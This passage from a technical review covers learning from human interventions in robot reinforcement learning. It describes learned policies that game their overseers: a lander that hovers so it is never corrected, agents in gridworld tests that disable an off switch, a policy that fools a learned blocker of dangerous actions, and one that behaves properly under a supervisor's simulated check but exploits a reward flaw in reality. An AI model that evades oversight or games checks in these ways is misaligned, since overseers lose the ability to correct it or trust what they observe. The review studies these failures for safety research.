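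The overseer's goal may explain some of the difference. A person teaching a robot to insert a peg would probably step in if the arm hung idle, as Teegavarapu and colleagues' participants did when progress stalled, and this would penalize the equivalent of hovering. A safety operator whose only job is to prevent damage has no reason to interrupt a robot that does nothing, so idling goes uncorrected, as hovering did under the lander's overseer.

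Adding a task reward closes that gap if the reward for success outweighs the penalties for interventions. *Res-HIL*, which trains real robot arms, gives 10 points for success and deducts 2 for failure. It also deducts 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018 points for the three steps before an intervention, but only for the first two interventions in an attempt, so these penalties total at most about 0.2 points. Before discounting, a robot that succeeds after repeated interventions scores about 9.8, compared with −2 for one that avoids every intervention but fails. The method also keeps a prior policy frozen and learns small adjustments to it, so it combines a task reward with the kind of anchor that RIFT uses.

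With larger penalties, a robot that still needs a lot of help can score higher by doing nothing than by finishing the task. In GAINS's simulated box-pushing task, the operator could take over up to 15 times per attempt, and each takeover lost the robot 1 point. A robot that earned its 10 points for success after 12 takeovers would total −2 before discounting, while one that did nothing and was left alone would total 0. Success without takeovers still earned the most, and GAINS reached a 94% success rate on this task. Its version for real robots also deducts 0.05 points per step, so that waiting lowers the total.

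A penalty that outweighs the task reward may be appropriate for catastrophes. In *Trial without Error* (2017), an early study of human intervention in video games, agents received the game's own reward and a penalty for attempting catastrophic actions, which a person blocked. The study also trained comparison agents that received the penalty but were not blocked. Their penalty was meant to exceed the most reward an agent could collect in an episode, but they still had to cause some catastrophes before they could learn to avoid them.

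A task reward can also leave out part of what the task requires. One of the tasks in *Res-HIL* was to fit a lid into an opening one edge at a time, because forcing it straight in could damage the parts. HIL-SERL did this in 84% of its final tests and pushed the lid straight through in the other 16%. If the test had checked only whether the lid was in the opening, HIL-SERL would have scored 100%.

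### Why this is not deception

An overseer who saw only the intervention rate would think that the hovering lander had mastered its task. The experiment's result can be explained without deception by the policy. To deceive someone, a system would need to represent what that person believes or can see, and act in a way that makes the belief false. The lander's policy maps its position and speed to engine commands. It would have learned the same behaviour if an invisible barrier had ended the same attempts at the same points and the training program had given the same penalties.

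The failure was also visible to anyone who watched a single flight, because the lander never came down. The policies kept it in the air even when the researchers tested them with the overseer switched off, so this behavior did not depend on an overseer being present. Testing without an overseer therefore reveals the failure only if someone also checks whether the lander has landed.

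## Which learning methods adapt to the overseer

The hovering lander's reward consisted only of interventions, but a policy trained on a task reward can also adapt to its overseer. Training may steer it away from situations where someone corrects it, or toward situations where someone rescues it. Whether either happens depends largely on how the learning program calculates value.

### Counting on a rescue

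In an example with invented numbers, a robot at the USB bench can approach the slot quickly or slowly. The quick approach always wedges the plug at a slant. From that position, the robot succeeds 20% of the time alone and 90% of the time with a corrector's help. The slow approach never wedges the plug, needs no help and succeeds 70% of the time. The reward for success is 1, with no discounting.

| What the critic uses to value the quick approach | Estimate | Approach the policy prefers | Success after the person leaves |
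|---|---|---|---|
| The average recorded outcome, including rescues | 0.9 | Quick | 20% |
| The value of the action that someone actually executed next | 0.9 | Quick | 20% |
| The value of the action the policy would have chosen next | 0.2 | Slow | 70% |

While the corrector is present, the policy that prefers the quick approach looks better because it succeeds 90% of the time instead of 70%. Its dependence on the corrector shows only when the corrector leaves. The policy can learn this dependence without representing the corrector in any way, because in every training episode a rescue was part of what followed the quick approach.

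The problem disappears if the robot learns to rescue the plug itself. The replay buffer contains the corrector's actions, so the policy may learn to back the plug out and straighten it. If the robot then succeeds 90% of the time from the wedged position, 0.9 is the right estimate for the robot alone. The estimate is misleading until then, and it stays misleading if the robot can't reproduce the rescue, for example because the person reached in and straightened the cable by hand.

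Wang and Wang (2026) argue in *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* that HIL-SERL's updates make too little use of successful interventions. They train their critic on the total reward that followed each short sequence of actions, whoever chose them. They designed their policy to compare its own action with one from the buffer and imitate whichever the critic rates higher. On a real USB task, their best version reached 99% success in 30 minutes, while HIL-SERL needed about five hours in their tests.

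In the ReF-HIL paper, Luo and colleagues object that with such a critic, a later human recovery can also raise the value of the robot's earlier mistakes. The policy still learns the rescue quickly, because in the wedged position the critic rates backing out above pushing. The critic also overrates the quick approach one step earlier, but this does less harm once the robot can rescue itself.

Wang and Wang's results don't show how large either effect is. They plan to compare their critic with an ordinary one while keeping the rest of the method fixed, but have not reported results. Their graphs also stop at each method's best checkpoint, so a policy that got worse later would look the same as one that stayed good.

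### Why HIL-SERL's values can still rise too far

Judging by its formulas alone, HIL-SERL belongs in the last row of the table, because its critic uses the policy's own next movement rather than the corrector's. A separate critic for the gripper uses the next gripper command with the highest estimated value, regardless of what the corrector did next.

Luo and colleagues warn operators that long interventions ending in success can still inflate the learner's value estimates. They don't explain the mechanism in detail, but missing data is a likely cause. If the corrector takes over every time the plug is wedged, the buffer contains many examples of backing out and none of pushing on. The update still requires a value for pushing on, so the network has to estimate it from similar examples, which all ended in success.

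The network's estimate can be inaccurate and still lead to the better choice. In the example, the true value of pushing on is 0.2. If the network estimates 0.55, the policy still prefers the slow approach, which has a value of 0.7. If the estimate is 0.75, the policy switches to the quick approach and wedges the plug more often. Short corrections reduce this risk because the robot regains control sooner, and the buffer then records where its own actions lead.

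Zhang and colleagues report a pattern that fits this explanation. While developing GAINS, they observed that robots often returned to undesired states even after repeated corrections, especially in real-world training. They attribute this to inflated values and list several causes:

- Human actions differ from those the policy would choose.
- The program makes many updates for each new piece of data.
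- The network only approximates the true values.
- Training favours actions whose values happen to be too high. If ten actions are all worth 0.5 and the estimates contain random errors, the highest estimate will usually be above 0.5.

A robot that learns alone can have all of these problems except the mismatch between human and robot actions, so repeated returns to a bad state do not prove that a corrected robot has come to depend on rescue. Zhang and colleagues didn't report how often the robots returned to bad states, and they didn't separate the causes.

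Liu and colleagues provide more direct evidence of inflated values in their PACT experiments, where they compared the critic's estimates with the rewards that followed. With PACT, which lowers the value of suspected mistakes before a rescue, people controlled 32.3% of the steps during training, compared with 47.1% for HIL-SERL. But PACT also trains the policy to match the human corrections directly, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the extra help under HIL-SERL was due to inflated values.

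### Learning as if no one will interrupt

Interventions that lower a robot's reward can teach it to avoid the work that leads to them. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for bringing in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. This cuts the average reward for going out from 1 to 0.5. If each trip replaces one round of sorting, the robot learns to stay inside, although its designers consider the outdoor work more important.

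Orseau and Armstrong wanted robots to learn as if no one would interrupt them again, a property they call *safe interruptibility*. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes it as learning a policy that would collect the most reward if interruptions stopped. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, such a system should neither seek nor avoid interruptions. The robot that stays indoors avoids them, and a robot that counts on rescue in effect seeks them.

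Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's behaviour instead of an event in its environment. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend this idea to any situation in which the executed action may differ from the one the policy chose. The cause could be a human takeover, a safety filter or a damaged motor. They add one function to the standard model of reinforcement learning:

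$$P_A(a\mid \pi,s),$$

the probability that the robot executes action $a$ in state $s$ when its policy is $\pi$. Without overrides, this is just the policy's own probability $\pi(a\mid s)$.

Learning methods differ in whether this function affects what they learn. *Direct reward maximization* looks for the policy with the highest total reward while the overrides are in force:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t \;\middle|\; \pi\right].$$

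Evolution strategies adapt to the overseer. They try many variations of a policy and move toward those that receive more reward, treating the overseer like any other part of the environment. They therefore favour policies that lead to fewer overrides that reduce reward.

*Q-learning* instead looks for values that satisfy

$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Bigl[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Bigr].$$

The function $P_A$ does not appear in this equation. An override changes which action the robot executes, and so which value the program updates, but not the value the equation assigns to each action. In the warehouse, the program records the shutdown as a separate action with a low value. Carrying a box is still worth 1, so the robot keeps trying to go outside however often someone stops it.

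*Sarsa* is a similar method that uses one particular next action instead of the best one:

$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\bigl[Q(s',a')\bigr].$$

When someone may override the robot, the next action $a'$ in Sarsa's update can mean two things. *Virtual Sarsa* uses the action the policy would have chosen. Once the policy settles on the actions with the highest values, this gives the same result as Q-learning. Orseau and Armstrong had already proposed this version under the name Safe Sarsa. *Empirical Sarsa* uses the action the robot executed, so the consequences of an override count against the earlier actions that led to it.

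Orseau and Armstrong show the effect in a two-state example with a discount factor of 0.5. One route gives a reward of 1 per step and is worth 2 in total if uninterrupted, but it passes through a state where a person may force an action that gives no reward. The other route gives 0.9 per step without interruptions and is worth 1.8. If the person interrupts at least half the time, the first route is worth at most 1.75, and Sarsa learns to take the second.

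Empirical Sarsa adapts only partly. It accounts for overrides on later steps, but it compares actions for the current step as if the robot will always execute the one chosen. It can therefore learn to avoid a place where overrides happen, but once there, it can't learn to favor an action for not triggering an override. Direct reward maximization can learn to do both.

### Three toy tests

Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions in an environment with three states. In the first, the policy chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. Completing the task properly then gives a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, exploiting a flaw in the reward function gives 1 in simulation and 3 in reality, and aborting gives −3. Before a policy acts in reality, a supervisor checks what it would do in simulation and forces it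 to abort if it would exploit the flaw there.

They also used two small grid worlds from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. In one, an overseer may stop the policy on its way to a goal unless it first takes a detour to disable the off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky lies on the direct route. Drinking it gives a small reward but replaces 90% of later moves with random ones, which in this version tend to lead away from the goal.

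The expected rewards in this table follow from the rules of the three-state test. A policy that chose reality and always completed the task properly would earn 1.8.

| Method | Behaviour in the three-state test | Expected reward | Disables off switch? | Drinks whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Chooses reality, exploits in both | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Chooses reality, exploits in both | −2.6 | No | Yes |
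| Empirical Sarsa | Chooses simulation, exploits in both | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Chooses reality, exploits there, completes the task in simulation | 2.7 | Yes | No |

In the three-state test, each method produced the same policy in all 100 training runs. The off-switch result for virtual Sarsa is less certain, because individual runs moved back and forth between strategies during training.

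The results also show that whether a method adapts to overrides depends on which next action its update uses. *AI Safety Gridworlds* had found that Sarsa adapted to such changes and Q-learning ignored them. According to Langlois and Everitt, the paper tentatively attributed this difference to the fact that Sarsa learns about the policy it is currently following and Q-learning doesn't. But virtual Sarsa also learns about its current policy, and it ignores overrides.

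In these toy demonstrations, the researchers built in the flawed reward, the rule for overrides and a way around the supervisor. The experiments confirm that the equations have the predicted consequences, but they don't show how often a robot would find a way around its supervisor.

### The cost of ignoring the overseer

Q-learning earned the lowest reward in the three-state test, yet Langlois and Everitt argue that it may be preferable there. The Q-learning agent tries to exploit the flaw every time and the supervisor always catches it, so the designers can see that the reward needs fixing. Evolution strategies found a policy that passes the supervisor's check and then exploits the flaw in reality. The search favoured such policies because they earned more reward, and no intention to deceive was needed. But a designer who looked only at the simulation would see a policy that did its task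 properly.

Ignoring the overseer has a drawback, as the whisky test shows. Q-learning treats the random moves after the drink as overrides, so it learns as if they would never happen again and keeps drinking. It also can't learn from the fact that a person took over, though it can learn from what the person then did, because the log contains those actions and their results.

This limitation matters most when the overseer knows something that the reward omits. Suppose a robot seats the plug but scratches the motherboard, and the success classifier checks only the plug. The overseer may step in every time because of the scratches. If the learner ignores overrides, nothing trains it to stop scratching, since it gets the same reward either way. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has already given the robot a correct reward, in which case the robot loses nothing by ignoring interruptions.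 In practice, people often step in because the reward is incomplete.

The advantage of visible faults also depends on someone seeing them. A learner that never adapts to being stopped needs someone to stop it every time, including late in training, when the corrector may be tired. Its faults are easier to see than those of a learner that adapts, but its training does less to reduce them.

### What the proofs assume

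The proofs that Q-learning ignores overrides assume that the program keeps a table with a separate value for each action in each state, and that the robot executes every action in every state infinitely often. Overrides interfere with the second assumption because a corrector takes over when the robot is about to do something bad. If the corrector always succeeds, the table never gets an entry for what would have happened.

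For this reason, Orseau and Armstrong don't allow interruptions to be certain, although their probability may rise toward 1. In a simple version of one of their schedules, the robot explores at random with probability $1/\sqrt{n}$ on its $n$th visit to a state, and the overseer leaves it alone with probability $1/\sqrt{n}$. With four actions, the chance that the robot tries a particular action that neither it nor the overseer favours is

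$$\frac14\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt n}=\frac{1}{4n}.$$

The sum of these chances grows without limit, so the robot eventually tries the action as often as the proof requires. But in the first million visits to that state, it tries the action only 3.6 times on average. An entire training run on the USB bench has about 50,000 steps, and the robot almost never returns to exactly the same state because two camera images are almost never identical.

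Langlois and Everitt needed a similar method in their experiment, so they swapped the policy's choice 10% of the time to guarantee that it experienced both simulation and reality. On a real robot, a corrector could occasionally let a bad action continue, but only where the consequences would be harmless.

A neural network takes the place of the table and estimates values even for states and actions it has never seen. This makes learning on a robot possible, but it also lets the results of a rescue affect the estimated value of actions that the corrector prevented. The equation still has no term for the overseer, who influences learning through the data, as with the wedged plug. Nothing in HIL-SERL's update rule inherently makes it depend on rescue, but the theory can't guarantee that a trained network won't.

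The theory also does not cover some widely used methods. Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether methods that adjust a policy directly, without learning values first, could easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tried one of these, REINFORCE, in a one-step test that mostly executed the actions a policy was least likely to choose. REINFORCE behaved differently from all four methods in the table, and they left the explanation to future work.

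### Penalties and logs that include the overseer

An intervention penalty makes the reward depend on the overseer, so even Q-learning adapts to the overseer. Suppose the warehouse robot loses 1 point whenever someone shuts it down in the rain. Q-learning still ignores the shutdown itself and values the box at 1. But the penalty subtracts an average of 0.5 per trip, which leaves 0.5. Sorting is worth 0.6, so the robot stays indoors again.

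RLIF and GAINS use such penalties deliberately, so that the policy learns from the fact that a person objected. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) does this even more directly, by training a critic to give positive values to human actions and negative values to the robot actions that a person overrode. The purpose of training in these methods is to adapt to the overseer, which safe interruptibility would prevent.

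How well this works depends on the overseer's judgement. Going by the corrections that Teegavarapu and colleagues scored, a critic that always ranked the human's action above the robot's would be wrong in roughly 30% to 48% of cases, depending on who made the corrections.

How a program records a takeover can have the same effect as a penalty. When someone overrides the robot, the log can store either the action the robot executed or the one it had chosen. If it stores the chosen action, the override looks like a consequence of that action. Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning would learn from such a log to avoid the whisky, because the log would show that drinking it leads to random movement.

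On the USB bench, the same choice would encourage the robot to depend on the corrector. If the log recorded the robot's command to push while the corrector was backing the plug out, pushing on a wedged plug would usually appear to succeed, and Q-learning would value pushing at 0.9. HIL-SERL avoids this by storing the corrector's action instead.

A designer could in principle record some changes as overrides and others as consequences, so that a robot learned to protect its motors but not to avoid being interrupted. Langlois and Everitt note that this works only if the override depends on what the policy does in the current state. Their simulated supervisor's overrides also depended on what the policy would do in a different state, and no log of individual steps can represent that as a simple consequence.

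### Evidence from physical robots

Researchers observed inflated values on physical robots, and Zhang and colleagues saw robots return to bad states after repeated corrections. Both observations are consistent with dependence on rescue, but none of the experiments tested whether rescues during training had made a robot more likely to get into trouble.

Policies trained with human rescues do not always remain dependent on them. HIL-SERL achieved its perfect score on the USB task in a test without a corrector. In the ReF-HIL experiments, Luo and colleagues tested the final policies without human help in 60 episodes for each of five tasks. Their own method succeeded in 91.7% to 100% of episodes, depending on the task. HIL-SERL succeeded in at most 16.7% under the same training schedule, but its policies may have had too little time to learn, so the low rate is not evidence that they depended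 on rescues.

Success rates from training are harder to interpret, because a robot that relies on human help looks successful if researchers count assisted attempts as successes. In their real-robot tests, Zhang and colleagues avoided this mistake by counting any episode with an intervention as a failure. This rule may underrate the robot, because some interrupted attempts might have succeeded without help.

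Learned policies have avoided correction mainly in simulation, as with the lander that stayed in the air. Langlois and Everitt also mention *Trial without Error*, the video-game study, in which a policy learned to produce inputs that fooled a program trained to block dangerous actions. That policy was a neural network, so this kind of adaptation isn't limited to methods that use tables.

The robot arms in these experiments had few opportunities to do anything similar. An arm confined to a small workspace can't press an off switch across the room. HIL-SERL also crops its camera images to the area around the task, so the policy has little chance of learning to behave differently when it sees a person. A policy can come to rely on human rescue without either ability, so this is the more plausible problem for a robot on a bench.

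Researchers could test whether rescues had inflated the critic's value estimates by returning a trained robot to the positions where people had taken over and letting it continue alone. If the critic predicted a 90% chance of success and the robot succeeded 20% of the time, the rescues had probably inflated the estimates. Researchers could also check whether the robot had learned to head for those positions by counting how often it reached them on its own and comparing that count with the count for a robot trained from the same demonstrations without rescues.

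## Training methods that tolerate a flawed corrector, and what they rely on

A learning program can make up for a person's mistake only if it has other information about what would have worked better. Several research groups have designed methods for learning from flawed correctors. The methods look quite different, but most of them get that information from a signal of task success that does not depend on the corrections.

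### How a robot can surpass its corrector

Luo and colleagues compared HIL-SERL with imitation on twelve tasks, including the USB insertion. For ten of the tasks, they trained the imitation policy with HG-DAgger and gave it as many demonstrations and episodes as HIL-SERL, and about as many corrections. Across all twelve tasks, the imitation policies succeeded in 49.7% of tests on average. The HIL-SERL policies succeeded in every test and took 5.4 seconds per attempt, compared with 9.6 for the imitation policies.

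Corrections were impractical on the other two tasks, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower and flipping an object in a pan, so the imitation policies learned from 50 and 200 demonstrations instead. Excluding these two tasks raises the imitation average only to 54%. The gap varied widely by task. Imitation succeeded 95% of the time at clipping a cable into place, 26% at the USB insertion and 2% at fitting a timing belt.

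Both kinds of policy learned from about the same amount of human data, but HIL-SERL also had a classifier that detected which attempts succeeded. With that signal, a learner can combine the good parts of flawed corrections. Suppose the corrector rescues a wedged plug twice. In the first rescue, straightening the plug takes 10 steps and pushing it in takes 30. In the second, straightening takes 30 steps and pushing takes 10. Both rescues take 40 steps and pass through the same position, with the plug straight in front of the slot. With a discount factor of 0.98 and a reward of 1 for success, finishing in 40 steps is worth 0.45. A robot that joins the two quick parts finishes in 20 steps, which is worth 0.67, even though nobody showed it a 20-step rescue. Imitation training doesn't favor the quick parts, so an imitation policy learns a mixture of quick and slow.

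The robot also learns from its own attempts. Luo and colleagues plotted where the arm went while it learned to push a memory card into a slot. Over time, the arm's positions formed a funnel, wide at the start and narrow at the slot. Inside the funnel, small changes to an action greatly changed the critic's estimate, which suggests that the critic had learned which small errors matter. The positions were more scattered under HG-DAgger, which never compares an action with its result.

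A robot that never succeeds learns little from a success signal. Luo and colleagues tried HIL-SERL without demonstrations or corrections on three tasks, and it failed every test. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it succeeded every time at flipping an object, 48% of the time with the memory card, and never at assembling a car dashboard. On the harder tasks, people had to help the robot reach its first successes, and the classifier then allowed it to improve on what they had shown it.

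HIL-SERL can do worse than imitation. Zhao and colleagues tested both on four tasks, with 15 trials each and at most 65 minutes of training. HIL-SERL matched HG-DAgger at closing a bin but succeeded less often on the other three tasks: 27% against 53% at pushing a T-shaped block, 47% against 87% at picking up a spoon, and 0% against 53% at hanging a decorative knot. The arm could move up to 30 centimetres in each direction and rotate freely, and Zhao and colleagues think reinforcement learning needed more time to explore this larger space. A robot whose success is checked separately can surpass its corrector, but it first has to succeed often enough to learn what distinguishes success from failure.

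### Relying on the person's timing

RLIF has no success signal, so when the corrector steers badly, the correct information has to come from the timing of their interventions. RLIF's guarantee depends on the smaller of two shortfalls, that of the corrector's own actions ($L_{\text{exp}}$) and that of the policy they judge by ($L_{\text{ref}}$). Luo and colleagues also derived a limit for DAgger that always uses $L_{\text{exp}}$. Both limits add the term $\delta\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

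Someone who can easily tell a good insertion from a bad one but uses a SpaceMouse very poorly might have an $L_{\text{ref}}$ of 5 and an $L_{\text{exp}}$ of 60, out of a possible 100. If the added term is 0.5, the RLIF policy falls short by at most 5.5 and the DAgger policy by at most 60.5.

The proof allows the overseer to make mistakes about when to step in, as long as they are right more than half the time. The limit describes the policy that unlimited data would produce, so it is the same whether the overseer is right 51% or 95% of the time. In practice, telling a good action from a bad one would take roughly 10,000 times as many observations with the 51% overseer as with the 95% one. The overseer must also be right more than half the time in every state. If a blocked view makes them wrong more often than right in one position, a robot that learns to avoid interventions will act badly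 there, however much data it has.

Luo and colleagues tested timing and steering separately on a simulated walking robot, using one program to judge when to intervene and another to supply the corrective actions. Poor judgement lowered RLIF's score more than poor steering did. With a good judge and a corrector that could reach only about 20% of the reference score, RLIF scored 103, compared with 12 for HG-DAgger. With a poor judge and an excellent corrector, RLIF averaged 79, but the results varied enormously between runs. When both were poor, it scored 34.

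### Takeovers at inconsistent moments

Zhang and colleagues designed GAINS for people who might take over at different moments in the same situation. For each action, its critics estimate 25 points on the distribution of possible returns instead of just the mean. When the robot acts, the program samples several candidate actions from the policy and executes the one with the best lower tail:

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_i\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)}\;\sum_{\tau_k\le\tau_{\text{th}}} z_k(s_t,a_i).$$

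Here $z_k$ is the return at quantile $\tau_k$, so a tenth of outcomes fall below the value at quantile 0.1. The threshold $\tau_{\text{th}}$ was 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the task. The policy still trains on the average return.

In the earlier example, the tilted push pays 10 if the corrector allows it and −1 if they take over. The robot switched to a slower manoeuvre worth 3 when the chance of a takeover rose from 0.5 to 0.8. A program that scores actions only by the lower half of their possible payoffs would choose the slower manoeuvre in both cases, because the lower half for the push averages −1 each time. The corrector still influences this program, which would choose the push if the chance of a takeover fell below about 0.32. But when the corrector is inconsistent, the uncertainty counts against the action.

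GAINS reached a 94% success rate on the simulated box-pushing task, 44 points above RLIF and 67 above HIL-SERL. Zhang and colleagues had also given RLIF the success rewards and safety penalties, so a better reward doesn't explain GAINS's lead over it. When they replaced the lower-tail rule with ordinary sampling, success fell by 13.4% and the robot averaged 28 more safety violations during training. Success fell further, by 30.7%, when they removed an adjustment that stops the training program from damping its response to the 10-point success reward. That adjustment would also be useful with a perfectly consistent corrector, so some of GAINS's advantage has little to do with human inconsistency.

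As in the cabinet-opening test, trained programs supplied the corrective actions in all the simulations. For the box task and a rope-straightening task, Zhang and colleagues had trained these programs with GAINS, using rewards for partial progress. All the methods compared had the same help, but the results do not show how well GAINS works with clumsy corrections. Two tests on real robots, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug, are better evidence of that because people also supplied the actions. GAINS reached over 90% success within 35 to 60 minutes, and its final attempts were shorter than the human demonstrations.

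GAINS relies on the success reward. Without it, every remaining reward would be zero or negative, and the lower-tail rule would favour whichever action was least likely to lead to a takeover, even if that action did not advance the task.

### Rewarding corrections without rewarding the mistake

A clumsy correction may still point the robot in a useful direction. In Q-OIL, Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore add a small bonus $b$ to every step that a person controls, to encourage the robot to explore what people do. This would be dangerous with a single critic, which would also credit the bonus to the mistake that caused the takeover. With the settings for their two-armed robot (a bonus of 0.1 per step and a discount factor of 0.97), a 30-step takeover would add about 2 points in bonuses. If completing the task earned 1 point, the robot would get more reward for causing the takeover than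 for completing the task.

Q-OIL avoids this with two critics. The task critic learns only from the task reward. The optimistic critic includes the bonus for the current step but uses the task critic's estimate for everything after it. Their targets are

$$y_{\text{task}}=r+\gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a'),\qquad y_{\text{opt}}=r+b+\gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a'),$$

where $b$ is zero when the robot is in control. The policy follows the optimistic critic, along with a weak pull toward imitating the corrections. Each human action gains 0.1, but the robot's last action before the takeover gains nothing.

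As expected, removing the second critic hurt performance. In simulation, success with one critic fell as the bonus grew, while success with two stayed stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5. In a simple grid world, the policy trained with one critic got stuck before reaching its goal.

Teegavarapu and colleagues also used Q-OIL to improve a pretrained policy for the two-armed robot. They compared it with a method that combined reinforcement learning with imitation of the corrections, which is equivalent to Q-OIL with a bonus of zero. At putting a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, Q-OIL succeeded in 50% of 30 tests and the comparison method in none, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. Q-OIL also needed 17 takeovers while learning this task, compared with 36 for the other method. At pouring coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker, Q-OIL succeeded in 70% of 10 tests and the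 comparison method in 30%, but with so few tests that difference could easily be chance.

The bonus could bias the final policy toward human habits. Teegavarapu and colleagues argue that it fades as interventions become rarer, because human-controlled steps then make up a smaller share of the replay buffer. That is true if training runs long enough, but people still controlled 18.1% of all steps in the bag task and 10.7% in the coffee task, so the bonus had not disappeared by the end.

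In simulation, Q-OIL's lead was largest with the weakest correctors. With perfect correctors, most methods did well and imitation was competitive. Without a task reward, the task critic would learn a value of zero for every action. The optimistic critic would then assign $b$ to human actions and zero to all others, so Q-OIL would reduce to imitation and copy the corrector's mistakes.

### Deciding when to copy

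Some methods copy corrections only where they seem trustworthy. Zhao and colleagues' method, SiLRI, looks at how much human actions vary. It fits a normal distribution to the recorded human actions, with mean $h(s)$ and average spread $\sigma(s)$ in each state, and trains the policy to minimize

$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda(s)}\Bigl[-Q(s,\pi(s))+\lambda(s)\,\lVert\pi(s)-h(s)\rVert^2\Bigr].$$

The weight $\lambda(s)$ sets the balance between imitation and the critic. It rises when the squared distance between the policy and the human average exceeds $6\,\sigma(s)+0.1$, where $\sigma(s)$ is the spread among people, and falls when the distance is smaller. This limit is only 0.22 when the spread is 0.02, but 1.3 when the spread is 0.2, which lets the critic move the policy much further from the human average. On one task, the average weight rose above 1 early in training, which favours imitation, and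 later settled around 0.3, which gives the critic about three quarters of the total weight.

SiLRI reached a 90% success rate in at most half the time that HIL-SERL needed, and it hung the knot in all 15 tests. On the bin-closing task, removing the critic term greatly reduced success, while removing imitation delayed learning by about 13 minutes. A fixed weight of 0.5 gave a fast start, but success later fell as more flawed corrections arrived. These results suggest that imitation mainly saves time and that the critic allows the policy to keep improving.

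SiLRI was also less sensitive to who was teaching. Zhao and colleagues had one skilled and one unskilled operator train policies to push the T-shaped block. Near the end of the hour, SiLRI averaged about 74% success, while HG-DAgger averaged 63%, with a lower confidence limit of 40%. This was a small test, with only two operators.

Consistent corrections can still be bad. If the operator always takes the same detour, the spread is small, so SiLRI holds the policy close to the detour. The method therefore handles random error better than systematic error, because its limit on the policy is tightest when the error is systematic. The critic can still pull the policy toward a shorter route, but the critic's share of the total weight shrinks as $\lambda$ grows.

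Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, use the critic to decide how much to trust a correction. For each state where a person intervened, their program compares the value of the human action $a_h$ with that of the current policy's action $a_\pi$:

$$g(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(Q(s,a_h)-Q(s,a_\pi))}}.$$

The larger $g(s)$ is, the more strongly training moves the policy toward the human action and away from the robot action that the person overrode. This lets the policy depart from old corrections once it has found better actions. But if the critic's values lie between 0 and 1, as the success reward does, $g(s)$ can only range from 0.27 to 0.73, so even a correction that the critic scores as useless would keep some influence.

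Keeping some of that influence can be useful, because the critic may miss something. In one of Mo and colleagues' tasks, the robot has to press a bell, and the success signal records only whether it does. People also wanted the arm to come down from above so that it wouldn't knock the bell over, and they intervened when it strayed. Without the preference term, the policy tended to make contact quickly and often moved sideways close to the bell. Someone who relied only on the success signal would have discarded these corrections as unnecessary.

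### Picking out the good parts of a takeover

To keep a humanoid from copying its operators' hesitation, *ROVE* separates useful movements from fumbling by estimating how much progress each short stretch of a recording makes. Each step subtracts 1 point and a failed attempt subtracts 500, so the value of a state roughly measures how quickly and reliably the robot can finish from there.

The recordings mix good recoveries with bad ones, and an ordinary average would underestimate what is possible from a given position. The training program therefore gives more weight to good outcomes. If $y$ is the target for a state and $V(s)$ the current estimate, it minimizes

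$$\bigl|\,0.7-\mathbf 1\{y<V(s)\}\,\bigr|\,\bigl(y-V(s)\bigr)^2,$$

where $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. Errors count with a weight of 0.7 if the outcome was better than the estimate and 0.3 if it was worse. If half of the recoveries from some position are worth −10 and half −50, the average is −30 but the estimate settles at −22.

The program then scores each stretch of 16 steps by adding its rewards to the change in value. Suppose the value rises from −100 to −75 as the operator moves bread toward a toaster slot. The rewards total −16 and the value rises by 25, so the stretch scores +9. If the operator hesitates and the value stays at −100, the stretch scores −16. The program labels the top 30% of stretches as good and the rest as bad, and the policy learns to produce actions like those in the good stretches.

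Over three rounds of new recordings and training, the success rate rose from 45% to 80% for wiping a whiteboard and from 57% to 87% for putting bread in a toaster. The data added in each round may explain some of these gains, since extra demonstrations alone improved the policy somewhat. It doesn't explain all of them, because imitating the same kind of takeovers had made the policy worse.

GAINS emphasizes bad outcomes and *ROVE* emphasizes good ones because they deal with different errors. GAINS has to choose actions while an unpredictable person might interrupt, so it makes sense to avoid risky ones. *ROVE* estimates what a robot could achieve from a position where operators often fumbled, and their average performance is a poor guide to that. But this optimism also gives more weight to recoveries that were lucky or mislabeled.

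The value estimates in *ROVE* depend on success and failure labels and on 180 videos per task of people doing the task themselves. Half of the videos show successful attempts. Without the videos, the critic overvalued half-wiped boards. A policy trained on those estimates would get a weaker training signal to finish wiping.

### When the same tired person sets the check

In some of these systems, the person who corrects the robot can also influence what counts as success. SiLRI's operators used a foot pedal to correct the success classifier's mistakes during training, and the program then retrained the classifier on their labels. This is useful because a classifier that is right 95% of the time on prepared examples can still make many mistakes when the robot reaches positions those examples did not cover. But it also means that an operator who is losing concentration affects both the corrections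 and the classifier that checks them.

Some classifier mistakes are also easier to miss than others. In SiLRI, an attempt ends when the classifier reports success. If the classifier fails to recognize a finished task, the robot keeps adjusting a plug that is already in, which is easy to notice. A false report of success ends the attempt just as a real success would, so a tired operator is probably more likely to miss it. This mistake rewards the robot for unfinished work.

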